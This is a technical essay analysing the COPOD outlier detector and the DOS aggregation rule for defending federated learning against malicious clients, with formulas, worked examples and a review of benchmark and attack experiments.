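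Li and colleagues start with an empirical copula, the share of rows that lie at or below a given point in every column. They then replace this joint share with the product of the separate tail probabilities and take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. The replacement is valid only if the columns are independent, in which case the copula is the same product for any dataset. So although COPOD is named after the copula, it does not estimate dependence between columns.

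The shortcut is practical because in a table with many columns, hardly any row lies below another in all of them, so nearly every row would have a joint share of 1/n and the scores would be useless. In *ECOD*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2022) give a version of this reason for a later method, Empirical-Cumulative-distribution-based Outlier Detection. They call independence a simplifying assumption and acknowledge that it appears quite strong. Their explanation drops the copula, but ECOD's published formula is the same as COPOD's, down to the choice of the right tail when the skewness is zero, so the two methods give the same scores.

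COPOD treats columns as independent, so it counts related columns repeatedly. If 20 columns were copies of one another, a row at the 10th percentile would add 20 × 2.303 = 46.1 to the left sum. That score corresponds to a one-in-10²⁰ event, even though one row in ten is that low. This matters for distance matrices because their columns tend to be closely related.

Second, COPOD can miss a row whose values are ordinary one by one but odd in combination. For example, a table might have the ten rows (1, 1), (2, 2) and so on up to (10, 10), but with (3, 8) in place of (3, 3) and (8, 3) in place of (8, 8). Only these two rows break the pattern, yet each scores 1.43, lower than every other row except (5, 5) and (6, 6). The rows (1, 1) and (10, 10), which fit the pattern, score 4.61.

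Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues (2026) build such cases for a large benchmark in *MacrOData*. They sample rows from a copula and then, in some columns, replace a percentile u with 1 − u or shuffle the values. These "dependence outliers" need not be extreme in any column. In the ECOD paper, Li and colleagues suggest that future versions could find blocks of highly correlated columns and compute a joint distribution within each block, though they expect this to need some tuning.

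### Ranks and the upper bound

A tail probability is a count divided by n, so it depends only on a value's rank in its column. Apart from ranks, the published score uses only the sign of each column's skewness. In the two-column example, row 5 has 16 in column 1, but any number above 6, whether 7 or 16 million, would give every row the same score.

The sign of the skewness does depend on the actual values, and it can change abruptly. If the 16 becomes 5.5, all the ranks stay the same, but column 1 now has negative skewness, so COPOD switches to that column's left tail. Row 5's score falls from 3.22 to 1.61, and row 3 now has the highest score.

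The score also has a ceiling. No tail probability is below 1/n, so no column can add more than ln n to a sum. For d columns and n rows,

score ≤ d · ln n

Row 5 reaches this limit, since 2 × ln 5 = 3.22. A row reaches the limit only if it alone has the most extreme value in every column, on the side that the winning sum counts. With ten rows and ten columns, the limit is 23.0. The range of scores is finite for any given table, although Li and colleagues give it as zero to infinity. They also stress that scores are for comparing rows within a table and are not probabilities of being an outlier.

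Ranking makes COPOD insensitive to units, because multiplying a column by a positive number changes neither the ranks nor the sign of the skewness. A column with huge values therefore can't dominate the others, as it would in a plain sum of distances. But COPOD also ignores the gaps between values. In the column 1, 2, 3, 10, 18, 19, 20, the 10 stands alone between two groups, yet it gets the lowest score because it is in the middle of the ranking. The ECOD paper acknowledges this weakness for data with several clusters, where an outlier may lie in neither tail.

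Rows that are extreme together also lower each other's scores. In a column of ten values, a single highest value has a right tail probability of 1/10 and adds 2.30 to the right sum. If four rows share the highest value, each has a probability of 4/10 and adds 0.92. Zhao's *Source code for pyod.utils.stat_models*, from the Python library PyOD, follows the same rule and gives tied values the largest of their possible tail probabilities.

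### The 2020 evaluation

Li and colleagues tested COPOD against nine other detectors on 30 public datasets with known outliers. COPOD had the highest mean AUC for detecting outliers, 0.825, and came first on 12 of the datasets. Isolation forest had the second-highest mean AUC, 0.809. It splits the data at random and treats rows that are quickly separated from the rest as outliers.

The COPOD paper also compared ways of using the tails. Average precision, the second measure in the table, puts more weight on whether the highest-scoring rows are outliers.

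| Tails used | Mean AUC | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Skewness-corrected | 0.825 | 0.565 |
| Both tails | 0.782 | 0.477 |
| Right only | 0.715 | 0.412 |
| Left only | 0.506 | 0.251 |

Using the left tail alone was barely better than guessing, so the outliers in most of these datasets must have high values. This may reflect what people choose to measure more than the nature of outliers in general. Skewness correction still beat using the right tail alone by a wide margin, which supports choosing the tail separately for each column.

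COPOD's lead over isolation forest is less convincing because it is small and the 30 datasets are not all independent. Six of them, including Arrhythmia and Pima, appear in two versions. COPOD's results also varied widely between datasets. Its AUC was about 0.99 on a breast-cancer dataset but 0.48, slightly worse than chance, on a speech dataset.

The ECOD paper doesn't add independent support. It uses the same 30 datasets, again reports a mean AUC of 0.825 against 0.809 for isolation forest, and doesn't include COPOD among its 11 competitors. The running times also match, with both papers reporting 5,376.59 seconds for a table with a million rows and 10,000 columns.

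### Later benchmarks

COPOD lost its lead in tests chosen by other researchers. In *Comparison of Outlier Detection Techniques for Structured Data*, Agarwal and Gupta (2021) ran 15 detectors on 20 datasets and had each one flag 10% of the rows. CBLOF, a clustering method, had the best average precision and recall.

Han, Hu and colleagues (2022), including two of COPOD's designers, compared 14 unsupervised detectors on 57 datasets in *ADBench* and found none that was statistically better than the rest. According to the paper, COPOD and ECOD are among the fastest detectors because they treat each column independently. When the team generated outliers that broke the dependence between columns, KNN and LOF, which compare each row with its nearest neighbours, performed best. The team also copied the outliers in their datasets up to six times, which reduced the median AUC of the unsupervised methods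 by 16%. Copied outliers are harder for COPOD to detect because of its rule for ties.

*Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (Diop, 2026) tests a new detector, WAND, on 47 of the ADBench datasets and finds that its AUC is on par with that of 16 other unsupervised detectors. WAND looks for outliers along many directions, not only along single columns. Diop notes that methods like COPOD and ECOD do best when an outlier stands out in a single column, and that they can't explain one that is unusual only in a combination of columns.

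Ding and colleagues argue that ADBench is too easy in one respect, since most of its outliers resemble random noise and stand out in many columns at once. Such outliers should suit COPOD. Their own benchmark has 2,446 datasets and 14 detectors. They chose most of the detectors because they had ranked first or second in earlier comparisons. The benchmark includes isolation forest, which has an average rank of 9.6, but not COPOD or ECOD. OutFormer, a pretrained neural network, has the best average rank, 4.8.

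None of these benchmarks used distance matrices from federated learning. They give no reason to think COPOD is especially accurate in general, though it is fast and has no settings to tune.

### The formula in PyOD

Most people who use COPOD are likely to call it from PyOD, which now offers more than 60 detectors. Its formula differs from the published one. In the paper, COPOD adds up each kind of tail over all columns and then takes the largest sum. The library code, by Li and Zhao, in *Source code for pyod.models.copod*, makes the choice inside each column and adds up afterwards:

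score = Σⱼ max( −ln Wᵢⱼ , (−ln Lᵢⱼ − ln Rᵢⱼ) / 2 )

Each column contributes the larger of its skewness-chosen tail score and the mean of its two tail scores. A value uniquely extreme in the other tail therefore contributes (ln n)/2, half the maximum. If the skewness is exactly zero, the code adds both tail scores, whereas the paper uses only the right one. The total score still cannot exceed d · ln n.

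Li and Zhao also wrote *Unsupervised Outlier Detection Using Empirical Cumulative Distribution Functions (ECOD)*. PyOD's version of ECOD takes the larger of the two tail scores in each column and adds them up. A column's skewness has no effect unless it is exactly zero. Taking the larger score in each column gives the highest sum that any combination of left and right tails could produce, without trying all 2^d combinations, which the ECOD paper dismisses as impractical.

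The two-column example gives these scores:

| Row | Published formula | PyOD's COPOD | PyOD's ECOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.83 | 1.37 | 2.53 |
| 2 | 1.83 | 1.49 | 1.83 |
| 3 | 2.12 | 1.32 | 2.12 |
| 4 | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| 5 | 3.22 | 3.22 | 3.22 |

All three formulas rank row 5 first, but they order the other rows differently. Row 3 is second under the published formula and last under PyOD's COPOD.

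One user, Hellsice (2024), noticed the mismatch and asked in *ECOD and COPOD decision functions switched*, a report on PyOD's GitHub page, whether the two functions had been swapped by accident. Swapping them back would not solve the problem, because both functions combine the tails within each column, while both papers combine them only after summing across columns. Li and colleagues state that their implementation of COPOD is the one in PyOD, so it is unclear whether the 2020 results came from the printed formula. Reproducing a result that relies on COPOD therefore requires knowing which formula produced it.

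## How distance matrices become client weights

DOS treats each distance matrix as an ordinary table and applies COPOD to it. Each client has one row and one column, and column j holds every client's distance from client j. A client gets a high score if its distances are extreme in many columns. The server averages each client's scores from the Euclidean and cosine matrices and gives clients with a high average little weight.

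### The rule

In each round, client i sends its full parameters, θ̂ᵢ, which a malicious client may have replaced with anything at all. In the algorithm by Alkhunaizi and colleagues, the server then takes five steps:

1. It computes the Euclidean and cosine distance matrices, M_E and M_C.
2. It applies COPOD to each matrix, which gives every client two scores, r_E and r_C.
3. It averages them: r = (r_E + r_C) / 2.
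4. It turns the averages into weights: wᵢ = exp(−rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ).
5. It forms the new global model: θ_new = Σᵢ wᵢ θ̂ᵢ.

The fourth step applies a softmax, a standard way of turning scores into positive weights that add up to 1. It uses the negative of each score, which Alkhunaizi and colleagues describe as a temperature of −1, so a higher score gives a lower weight. The ratio between two clients' weights depends only on the difference between their scores. A client that scores 1 point more than another gets 37% of the other's weight, and one that scores 5 points more gets 0.7%.

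Because COPOD's scores are logarithms, the exponential turns them back into probabilities. The largest of COPOD's three sums becomes the smallest of three products of tail probabilities. If P_E and P_C are a client's smallest products for the two matrices, then

wᵢ is proportional to √(P_E · P_C)

Benjamin and colleagues restate DOS in an appendix, but their softmax formula lacks the minus sign. As written, it would give the most unusual client the largest weight. This is probably a misprint, since DOS withstood several attacks in their tests.

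Unlike FedAvg, DOS ignores how much data each client has. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026), a study of small groups of hospitals, describes a skin-image dataset in which the largest centre holds 9,930 training images, 53.4% of the total, and the smallest holds 351. DOS would not give the largest centre more weight for having 28 times as much data as the smallest. But a malicious client gains nothing under DOS by lying about how many examples it has. According to the study, when a defence weights clients by size, its breaking point depends on the attackers' share of the data instead of their number, so in this dataset the largest centre would be a majority by itself if it were compromised.

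### The choice of COPOD

Alkhunaizi and colleagues explored three other detectors but give no results for them. Local outlier factor (LOF) compares the density of points around a row with the density around its nearest neighbours. K-means sorts rows into a chosen number of clusters, and a random forest combines many decision trees. They preferred COPOD because, unlike the others, it does not require choosing the percentage of abnormal clients in advance, and because it is fast on tables with many columns and its scores are easy to interpret.

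The argument about the percentage is weaker than it looks. COPOD in PyOD also accepts such a percentage, 10% by default, but Li and Zhao use it only to set the threshold that turns scores into yes-or-no labels. DOS uses the scores directly, so it doesn't need the threshold. LOF also produces scores without a percentage, but unlike COPOD, it needs a set number of neighbours, and that choice could matter a great deal with ten clients. If four attackers send the same update and LOF uses three neighbours, each attacker has three neighbours at distance zero and appears to be in a dense, normal group.

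The detector's speed hardly matters, since a distance matrix for ten clients has only ten columns. The models' millions of parameters affect how long it takes to compute the distances, but that time would be the same with any detector.

A distance matrix is interpretable because each column belongs to a client. If a hospital gets a high score, the server can identify which other hospitals it is far from and check whether it differs from all of them or only a few.

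### An example with five clients

Suppose a model has two parameters. Four honest clients send A = (10, 0), B = (9, 2), C = (12, 3) and D = (10, −2), and a malicious client sends M = (40, 4). The table below gives the Euclidean distances between them, and its last row shows the tail that skewness selects for each column.

| M_E | A | B | C | D | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2.24 | 3.61 | 2.00 | 30.3 |
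| B | 2.24 | 0 | 3.16 | 4.12 | 31.1 |
| C | 3.61 | 3.16 | 0 | 5.39 | 28.0 |
| D | 2.00 | 4.12 | 5.39 | 0 | 30.6 |
| M | 30.3 | 31.1 | 28.0 | 30.6 | 0 |
| Chosen tail | right | right | right | right | left |

M has the largest distance in each honest client's column, so its right tail probability there is 1/5. In its own column, M has the only small value, the zero on the diagonal, so skewness selects the left tail, where the probability is again 1/5. The product of the five probabilities is (1/5)⁵ = 1/3,125, the lowest value possible with five clients, and the score is ln 3,125 = 8.05.

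Client A's values in the five columns rank 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 2nd and 3rd from the smallest. The product of its left-tail probabilities is (1 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 3) / 3,125 = 36/3,125. This is smaller than its other two products, so its score is ln(3,125/36) = 4.46.

The cosine distances, multiplied by 1,000 to make them readable, are much less revealing:

| M_C × 1,000 | A | B | C | D | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
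| A | 0 | 23.8 | 29.9 | 19.4 | 5.0 |
| B | 23.8 | 0 | 0.3 | 85.3 | 7.1 |
| C | 29.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 96.3 | 10.5 |
| D | 19.4 | 85.3 | 96.3 | 0 | 43.8 |
| M | 5.0 | 7.1 | 10.5 | 43.8 | 0 |
| Chosen tail | left | right | right | right | right |

M points in a direction between A and B, so its cosine distances are unremarkable. The honest client D stands out more, because it points slightly downwards while B and C point upwards. With the products written as multiples of 1/3,125, the whole calculation fits in one table:

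| Client | P_E × 3,125 | P_C × 3,125 | r_E | r_C | Mean score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | 64 | 4.46 | 3.89 | 4.18 | 0.19 |
| B | 90 | 96 | 3.55 | 3.48 | 3.52 | 0.37 |
| C | 96 | 40 | 3.48 | 4.36 | 3.92 | 0.24 |
| D | 128 | 15 | 3.20 | 5.34 | 4.27 | 0.17 |
| M | 1 | 54 | 8.05 | 4.06 | 6.05 | 0.03 |

For client A, √(36 × 64) = 48. The corresponding numbers for the other clients are 93, 62, 44 and 7.3. Dividing each of the five numbers by their total, 254, gives the weights.

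The new global model is (10.99, 1.23), compared with (16.2, 1.4) for a plain average and (10.25, 0.75) for an average of the honest clients alone. DOS removed most of the damage to the first parameter. The error in the second parameter comes mainly from the honest clients' unequal weights, since B and C together have more than three times D's weight.

In this example, cosine distance helps the attacker. M's weight would be 0.003 with Euclidean scores alone, but averaging in an ordinary cosine score raises it to 0.03. Cosine distance can also work against an attacker, because a short update in a wrong direction may look normal in Euclidean distance, and the cosine score would then reduce its weight. An attacker who stands out in only one of the two matrices keeps more weight after averaging than that matrix alone would allow.

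The temperature and the averaging in DOS are choices that affect the result, although Alkhunaizi and colleagues describe the method as needing no hyperparameters, which are settings that someone must choose. Adding the two scores instead of averaging them would reduce M's weight to 0.003 but also raise B's to 0.52. A stronger penalty for outliers also widens the gaps between honest clients.

Other rules limit the penalty. *OCT-FedSIR* (2026), a method for eye images with unreliable labels, predicts which clients have noisy labels and multiplies each such client's weight by exp(−d̄), where d̄ is the client's distance from the nearest client with clean labels, divided by the largest such distance. Since d̄ is at most 1, the factor is never below exp(−1), or about 0.37. That suits an honest clinic with poor labels, whose model may still be useful, but it would leave M with too much weight. If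 the five clients had equal amounts of data and M were the only one predicted to have noisy labels, M would keep a weight of 0.084, almost three times what it gets from DOS.

### The same clients under PyOD's formula

These numbers come from the published COPOD formula, but the DOS paper does not specify whether it used that formula or PyOD's for its results. The next table compares the weights.

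| Client | Published formula | PyOD's formula | Published, Euclidean only | Published, cosine only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| B | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| C | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| D | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| M | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.003 | 0.20 |

PyOD's Euclidean scores are 2.97, 3.20, 4.06, 3.78 and 8.05 for A, B, C, D and M, and its cosine scores are 4.58, 3.37, 4.70, 6.14 and 3.25. M still has the highest Euclidean score but now has the lowest cosine score. The new global model is (11.12, 1.35), slightly worse than with the published formula. Switching formulas changes the honest clients' weights more than M's, halving D's and raising A's by almost half.

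The DOS paper contains no mathematical analysis of how these weights behave. The properties worked out below are original calculations from the formulas.

### A weight that never reaches zero

If M sends (400, 40) instead of (40, 4), its direction stays the same, so M_C does not change. The Euclidean distances from M grow to about 390, but the order of the distances in each column and the sign of each column's skewness stay the same. M therefore keeps the same score and its weight of 0.029.

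The server multiplies that weight by a vector ten times as long. M's contribution to the first parameter rises from 1.16 to 11.6, and the new global model becomes (21.4, 2.3). M could bring the first parameter to 100 by sending about (3118, 312). The ranks do not change however long M makes the vector, so the damage has no upper limit.

In DOS, making an update more extreme lowers its weight only while the update is still moving up the rankings. Once it is the farthest in every column, making it more extreme no longer changes its weight. The same holds with PyOD's formula, which also depends only on ranks and the sign of the skewness.

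The limit on COPOD's scores shows how small a weight can get. With n clients, neither score can exceed n · ln n, so exp(−r) is at least 1/nⁿ. Each of the n terms in the softmax denominator is at most 1. Hence

wᵢ ≥ 1 / nⁿ⁺¹

For ten clients, this guaranteed minimum weight is 10⁻¹¹, but actual weights are usually higher. A lone attacker who is extreme in every column of both matrices scores 23.0, while honest clients typically score about 8.5, so the attacker's weight is around 6 × 10⁻⁸. To move a parameter by 1, the attacker must send a value of about 17 million. Parameters are commonly stored as 32-bit numbers, which can go up to 3.4 × 10³⁸, so the format does not prevent the attack.

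Blanchard and colleagues' proof covers fixed non-zero weights. They remark that the server could cancel the attack by setting the attacker's weight to zero if it could identify the attacker. Once an attacker is the most distant client, the weights in DOS are fixed in practice, though not in general, and none of them is zero. In principle, then, a single client can move the DOS result as far as it likes by sending a larger vector, just as it can under FedAvg.

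Rank-based scores do have an advantage here. Ferenczi and colleagues combine cosine and Euclidean distances directly, so they first divide every Euclidean distance by the largest one to scale them to between 0 and 1. With M at (40, 4), the largest scaled distance between honest clients is 0.17, but with M at (400, 40), it is 0.014, and the honest clients are hard to tell apart. In DOS, a long malicious vector cannot distort the comparison between honest clients in this way.

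The server can close the loophole by limiting the length of each client's vector before averaging. Benjamin and colleagues, for example, shorten every gradient that is longer than the median length. In the five-client example the median is 10.2, so the server would shorten M's vector to (10.1, 1.0) whether M sent (40, 4) or (400, 40). It would also shorten honest client C's vector from (12, 3) to (9.9, 2.5). In DOS, it would make sense to apply this step to each client's change from the old global model, because shrinking the client's full parameters could damage a working model.

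### A penalty for central clients

Both small and large distances can raise a COPOD score. In the example, A is the most central honest client. Its average distance from the other three is 2.6, compared with 3.2 for B, 3.8 for D and 4.1 for C. Yet A has the highest Euclidean score of the four. With Euclidean distances alone, A would get a weight of 0.10, while D, which is farther out, would get 0.36.

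This happens because the published formula takes the largest of three sums. Skewness correctly selects the right tail in the columns of A, B, C and D, where the outlier is at the high end. But COPOD also computes the sum of all left tails, which is the largest of the three for a client close to everyone. A client gets the lowest score if it is neither very close to the others nor very far from them.

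The zeros on the diagonal also add to each client's left sum. A client's distance from itself is the smallest value in its column, so it adds ln n, or 1.61 with five clients. Every client gets this term, so it doesn't reflect how the client behaved.

A low value in a table of distances means agreement, which is usually a good sign, although low values can reasonably be treated as suspicious in an ordinary outlier problem. Penalizing low distances does remove one incentive for attackers, because DOS does not select an update for being closest to all the others. Blanchard and colleagues describe an attack on rules that do: most of the attackers send remote vectors to shift the average of all updates, and one more sends that average and is selected.

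PyOD's formula halves the penalty for an unusually small distance when skewness selects the right tail, and A then has the lowest Euclidean score in the example, 2.97. When skewness selects the left tail, which easily happens if nobody is attacking, the full penalty applies.

### Unequal weights without an attacker

If M drops out and the server applies DOS to the four honest clients, an ideal defence would do nothing and give each of them a weight of 0.25. DOS gives these weights instead:

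| Client | Published formula | PyOD's formula |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| B | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| C | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.12 | 0.09 |

D gets less than a third of B's weight under either formula, although it is only slightly different. COPOD uses only ranks, so it penalises the farthest client in each column however small the gap is. In all four Euclidean columns, the zero on the diagonal also makes the skewness negative, so COPOD uses the left tail and treats small distances as signs of an outlier.

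FedTether, a later rule described in *Cross-Attack Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026), avoids this by ignoring ordinary differences between clients. The server takes the median of the clients' changes for each parameter as a reference and gives every client an anomaly score, scaled by a robust measure of the clients' spread. It reduces a client's weight only if the score lies outside a "dead-zone" of width τ. When every client is within the zone, the weights depend only on how much data each client has, as in FedAvg.

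The paper concludes that FedTether has no downside when there is no attack. That is true only if every honest client falls inside the zone, and an unusual hospital might fall outside it. FedTether also requires someone to choose the threshold τ. DOS has no such threshold, but it has the disadvantage of reweighting honest clients in every round.

### Why most clients must be honest

DOS needs an honest majority, and the instructions for its code set the same limit. The five steps don't mention this requirement, but it arises from their use of the sign of the skewness.

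Consider a column in which a share p of the entries equals some large distance F and the others are close to zero. The average cubed deviation from the mean, which has the same sign as the skewness, is then approximately

p(1 − p)(1 − 2p) · F³

This is positive if p is below one half and negative if p is above it. COPOD therefore treats whichever distances are in the minority, large or small, as suspicious.

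Suppose six of ten clients are honest and send similar updates, while the other four all send the same distant vector. In an honest client's column, four of the ten entries are large. The skewness is positive, so COPOD uses the right tail, where the attackers' probability is 4/10. In an attacker's column, the six honest entries are large and the four attackers' entries are zero. The skewness is negative, so COPOD uses the left tail, where the attackers' probability is also 4/10. Each attacker scores 10 × ln(10/4) = 9.16.

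Honest clients score nearly as high as the attackers because they differ a little from each other. In each of the six honest clients' columns, the honest clients hold the six lowest ranks, and the negative logarithms of their left-tail probabilities add up to 7.24. In each of the four attackers' columns, they hold the six highest ranks, and the total is 1.89. An honest client's left sum therefore averages (6 × 7.24 + 4 × 1.89) / 6 = 8.50. The final score can't be lower than the left sum, so honest clients average at least 8.50, which is at most 0.67 points below the attackers.

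The next table repeats the calculation for other numbers of identical attackers. The figure for honest clients is a lower bound on their average score. The last column shows the attackers' combined weight if every honest client scored exactly at that bound and the two matrices gave the same scores.

| Attackers among ten clients | Score of each attacker | Honest average, at least | Attackers' combined weight |
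|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.0 | 8.5 | under 0.001% |
| 2 | 16.1 | 8.8 | 0.02% |
| 3 | 12.0 | 8.8 | 1.6% |
| 4 | 9.2 | 8.5 | 25% |
| 5 | 3.5 | 13.5 | over 99.9% |
| 6 | 3.1 | 15.1 | over 99.9% |

DOS is very effective against one or two such attackers, but its protection weakens well before they make up half of the clients. A 25% weight on a distant vector would ruin the model. PyOD's formula does somewhat better with four attackers, reducing their combined weight to 14%, because it gives them the same score of 9.16 but lowers the honest clients' average to 7.76.

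When exactly five of the ten clients are malicious, 1 − 2p is zero, and small differences determine the sign of the skewness. Because the honest updates vary while the malicious ones are identical, the skewness is slightly negative in the honest clients' columns and slightly positive in the attackers' columns. COPOD therefore selects the wrong tail in every column, so honest clients must be a strict majority when the malicious updates are identical and far from the honest ones.

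The result also depends on the updates being exact copies, since all four attackers get 4/10 only because their distances are tied. If their vectors differed even slightly, their tail probabilities in an honest column would be 1/10, 2/10, 3/10 and 4/10, and their average score would rise from 9.16 to 15.1. In their experiments, Benjamin and colleagues slightly vary the strength of each attacker's update at random so that a simple check for copies will not expose it. Against DOS, this variation would make the attackers easier to detect. A server could guard against exact copies by looking for zero distances between different clients.

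### Many clients, but only a few with weight

Each score is a sum over n columns, so consistent differences between clients grow with the number of clients. Suppose one honest client scores 0.1 more per column than another. With five clients, the total difference is 0.5, and the first client gets 61% of the second one's weight. With 40 clients, the difference is 4, and the first client gets only 1.8% of the second one's weight. If a client's position varied randomly from column to column, the per-column differences would partly cancel, but the total difference would still grow roughly in proportion to √n.

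The columns of a distance matrix often rank the clients in the same order. Suppose each honest update is a common part plus independent noise, and the noise has a different length sᵢ for each client, perhaps because the clients have different amounts of data. In a large model, the squared distance between clients i and j is then close to sᵢ² + sⱼ². A client with long noise is therefore far from every other client, so the order is the same in every column, except for the zeros on the diagonal. Cosine distances between full parameters usually give almost the same ranking, so adding a second matrix of these distances does little to even out the weights.

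In this simplified case, the weights can be calculated exactly. Let client q have the q-th shortest noise. It has rank 1 in its own column, rank q in the columns of the q − 1 clients with shorter noise, and rank q + 1 in the columns of the n − q clients with longer noise. The product of its left tails is

1 · q^(q−1) · (q + 1)^(n−q) / nⁿ

The right-tail product uses n + 1 − k in place of each rank k. In every column, the zero lies far below the other distances, so the skewness always has the same sign and the third product repeats one of the first two. Each client's weight is proportional to the smaller of the first two products.

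| Honest clients | Largest weight | Three largest weights together | Three equal weights together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 60% |
| 10 | 53% | 92% | 30% |
| 40 | 74% | 96% | 7.5% |

Almost all the weight goes to about three clients near the middle of the ranking, whether the federation has five clients or 40. Near the middle, a tail probability is about 1/2, and moving by one rank changes it by 1/n, or a fraction 2/n of its value. Over n columns, this changes the product by a factor of about (1 + 2/n)ⁿ, which approaches e² ≈ 7.4 as n grows, so each step away from the middle cuts the weight to roughly a seventh.

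PyOD's formula spreads the weight more widely. With ten clients, the largest weight is 31% and the three largest add up to 78%. Real clients' rankings would probably be less consistent than those in this model, which would also spread the weight.

When weight is concentrated on three of 40 clients, the average is noisier than an average of all 40 updates, and the model learns little from the other 37 datasets in that round. A malicious client that ranked in the middle could also receive most of the weight. Benjamin and colleagues similarly criticize outlier suppression for relying on a small subset of clients and so losing the diversity of data that is a main reason to collaborate. They expect this to be harmful when data are very heterogeneous, even if nobody attacks.

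Alkhunaizi and colleagues found that accuracy fell slightly as they added clients, and they attributed this to slower convergence. More concentrated weights could also have lowered accuracy, either separately or by slowing convergence, but they did not test this.

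## How well DOS worked in experiments

In 2022, Alkhunaizi and colleagues found that DOS kept a medical model close to its normal accuracy when up to half of the clients were malicious. Benjamin and colleagues later tested DOS with stronger attacks and fewer clients, and found that it failed against several attacks and sometimes did worse than plain averaging.

### The 2022 tests on chest X-rays

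The larger of the two datasets, CheXpert-small, has 191,456 chest X-rays for training. To test DOS on homogeneous data, Alkhunaizi and colleagues divided the images equally among ten clients and trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, for 100 rounds.

They compared DOS with FedAvg and three other defences. Krum selects a single client's update. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of the clients' values for each parameter separately. The trimmed mean drops a fraction of the highest and lowest values for each parameter and averages the rest. There were five attacks:

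- **Label flip:** one client flips labels.
- **Mixed:** two clients send Gaussian noise and two flip labels.
- **Noise:** four clients send Gaussian noise.
- **Noise and scaling:** four clients send a mix of noise and scaled parameters.
- **Crafted:** four clients use an attack designed against Krum.

The next table gives the global model's AUC for the first four, averaged over all rounds.

| Scenario | FedAvg | Median | Trimmed mean | Krum | DOS |
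|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Label flip | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Mixed | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Noise | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Noise and scaling | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.68 |

DOS has the best average, but its lead over the median comes entirely from the noise and scaling attack, where the median began to deteriorate at round 60. In the other four rows, the median matched DOS or beat it by 0.01. The label-flip row doesn't distinguish the defences from FedAvg, which lost only 0.01 with no defence.

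The trimmed mean may have failed under noise because of its settings. With four attackers among ten clients, it has to drop four values from each end to be sure of removing every malicious one, and the paper doesn't report how many the trimmed mean dropped.

Under the crafted attack, DOS had an AUC of 0.65, while Krum had 0.50, which is no better than guessing. This shows that DOS does not share Krum's particular weakness. The attackers did not know which aggregation rule the server used, so the experiment did not test DOS against an attacker who knew about it. Alkhunaizi and colleagues argue that an attack tailored to DOS would be hard to design because DOS combines three approaches (two distances and COPOD), but they did not try to design one.

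They also plotted each client's weight during training. The malicious clients' weights were almost always close to zero, so DOS was identifying the attackers, not just limiting the damage by chance.

Alkhunaizi and colleagues published the final version of the paper in September 2022, adding a comparison with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. The two methods performed about equally in most scenarios. The exception was when four of the ten clients sent noise, where DOS had an AUC of 0.69 and the geometric median had 0.625.

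### More attackers and more clients

The other dataset was HAM10000, which has 10,015 images of pigmented skin lesions. The ten clients had different mixtures of lesion types, and the model was a small network with two convolutional layers. In one attack, three clients sent noise. In another, two sent noise, one scaled up its full parameters and another reversed its own. DOS kept a high AUC in both cases, but the paper has no results for the other defences on these attacks.

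Alkhunaizi and colleagues then varied the malicious share with the number of clients fixed:

| Malicious share | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.70 | 0.695 | 0.697 | 0.696 | 0.711 | 0.710 | 0.554 |

DOS failed when 60% of clients were malicious, as expected of a method that assumes an honest majority. Its success at exactly 50% is more surprising, because five identical attackers among ten clients would receive nearly all the weight. The paper doesn't specify which attack it used in this test. If the attackers sent independent noise, their updates would have been far from each other and from the honest ones, and would not have formed a group of their own. The result therefore doesn't guarantee that DOS can withstand attackers who coordinate. *Federated Learning for Medical Image Analysis with Deep Neural Networks*, a review, repeats the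 50% figure without this qualification.

In another test, the malicious share stayed at 40% and the number of clients varied:

| Clients | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.725 | 0.700 | 0.692 | 0.674 |

Both tests include a case with ten clients, four of them malicious, but the AUC is 0.711 in one and 0.700 in the other. If they used the same images and attack, chance can change the result by about 0.01. That would also explain why the model seemed to do slightly better with four or five attackers than with none. A difference of 0.01 between two defences on the X-rays is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

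The decline from 5 to 40 clients is larger. Concentrated weights could have contributed to it, but it may have little to do with DOS and simply reflect each client having fewer training images. If the clients shared the 8,910 training images of HAM10000 equally, each had 1,782 images in the smallest federation and about 223 in the largest. In a test by Benjamin and colleagues on CIFAR-10 with no attackers, FedAvg's score fell from 89.1% with 5 clients to 67.4% with 50, as the number of images per client fell from 10,000 to 1,000.

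The evidence that DOS works on heterogeneous data is weaker than it appears. In the final version of the paper, the DOS team also divided HAM10000 among ten clients in five random ways and got AUCs between 0.69 and 0.71. They call these divisions non-IID but do not measure how much the clients' data differed, and a random division can leave clients with quite similar data.

### The FedSECA comparison

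Benjamin and colleagues compared FedSECA, their own sign-based method, with ten existing defences, including DOS. They released the work in 2024 and published it at a computer-vision workshop in 2025. Karthik Nandakumar is an author of both the DOS and FedSECA papers, so the team is unlikely to have misunderstood DOS. But they were testing a rival to it, and they programmed all the defences themselves.

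They used three datasets, with two malicious clients in each federation:

| Dataset | Content | Clients | Malicious share | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Everyday photographs | 5 | 40% | ResNet-18, trained from scratch |
| EuroSAT | Satellite images, divided by region | 7 | 29% | DeiT-S, pretrained |
| FedISIC | Skin lesions, divided by hospital | 6 | 33% | ConvNeXt-nano, pretrained |

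The attackers knew the aggregation rule and could see every honest update. They used label flipping and six other attacks:

- **ALIE** ("A Little Is Enough") shifts the parameters slightly, staying within the spread of the honest updates.
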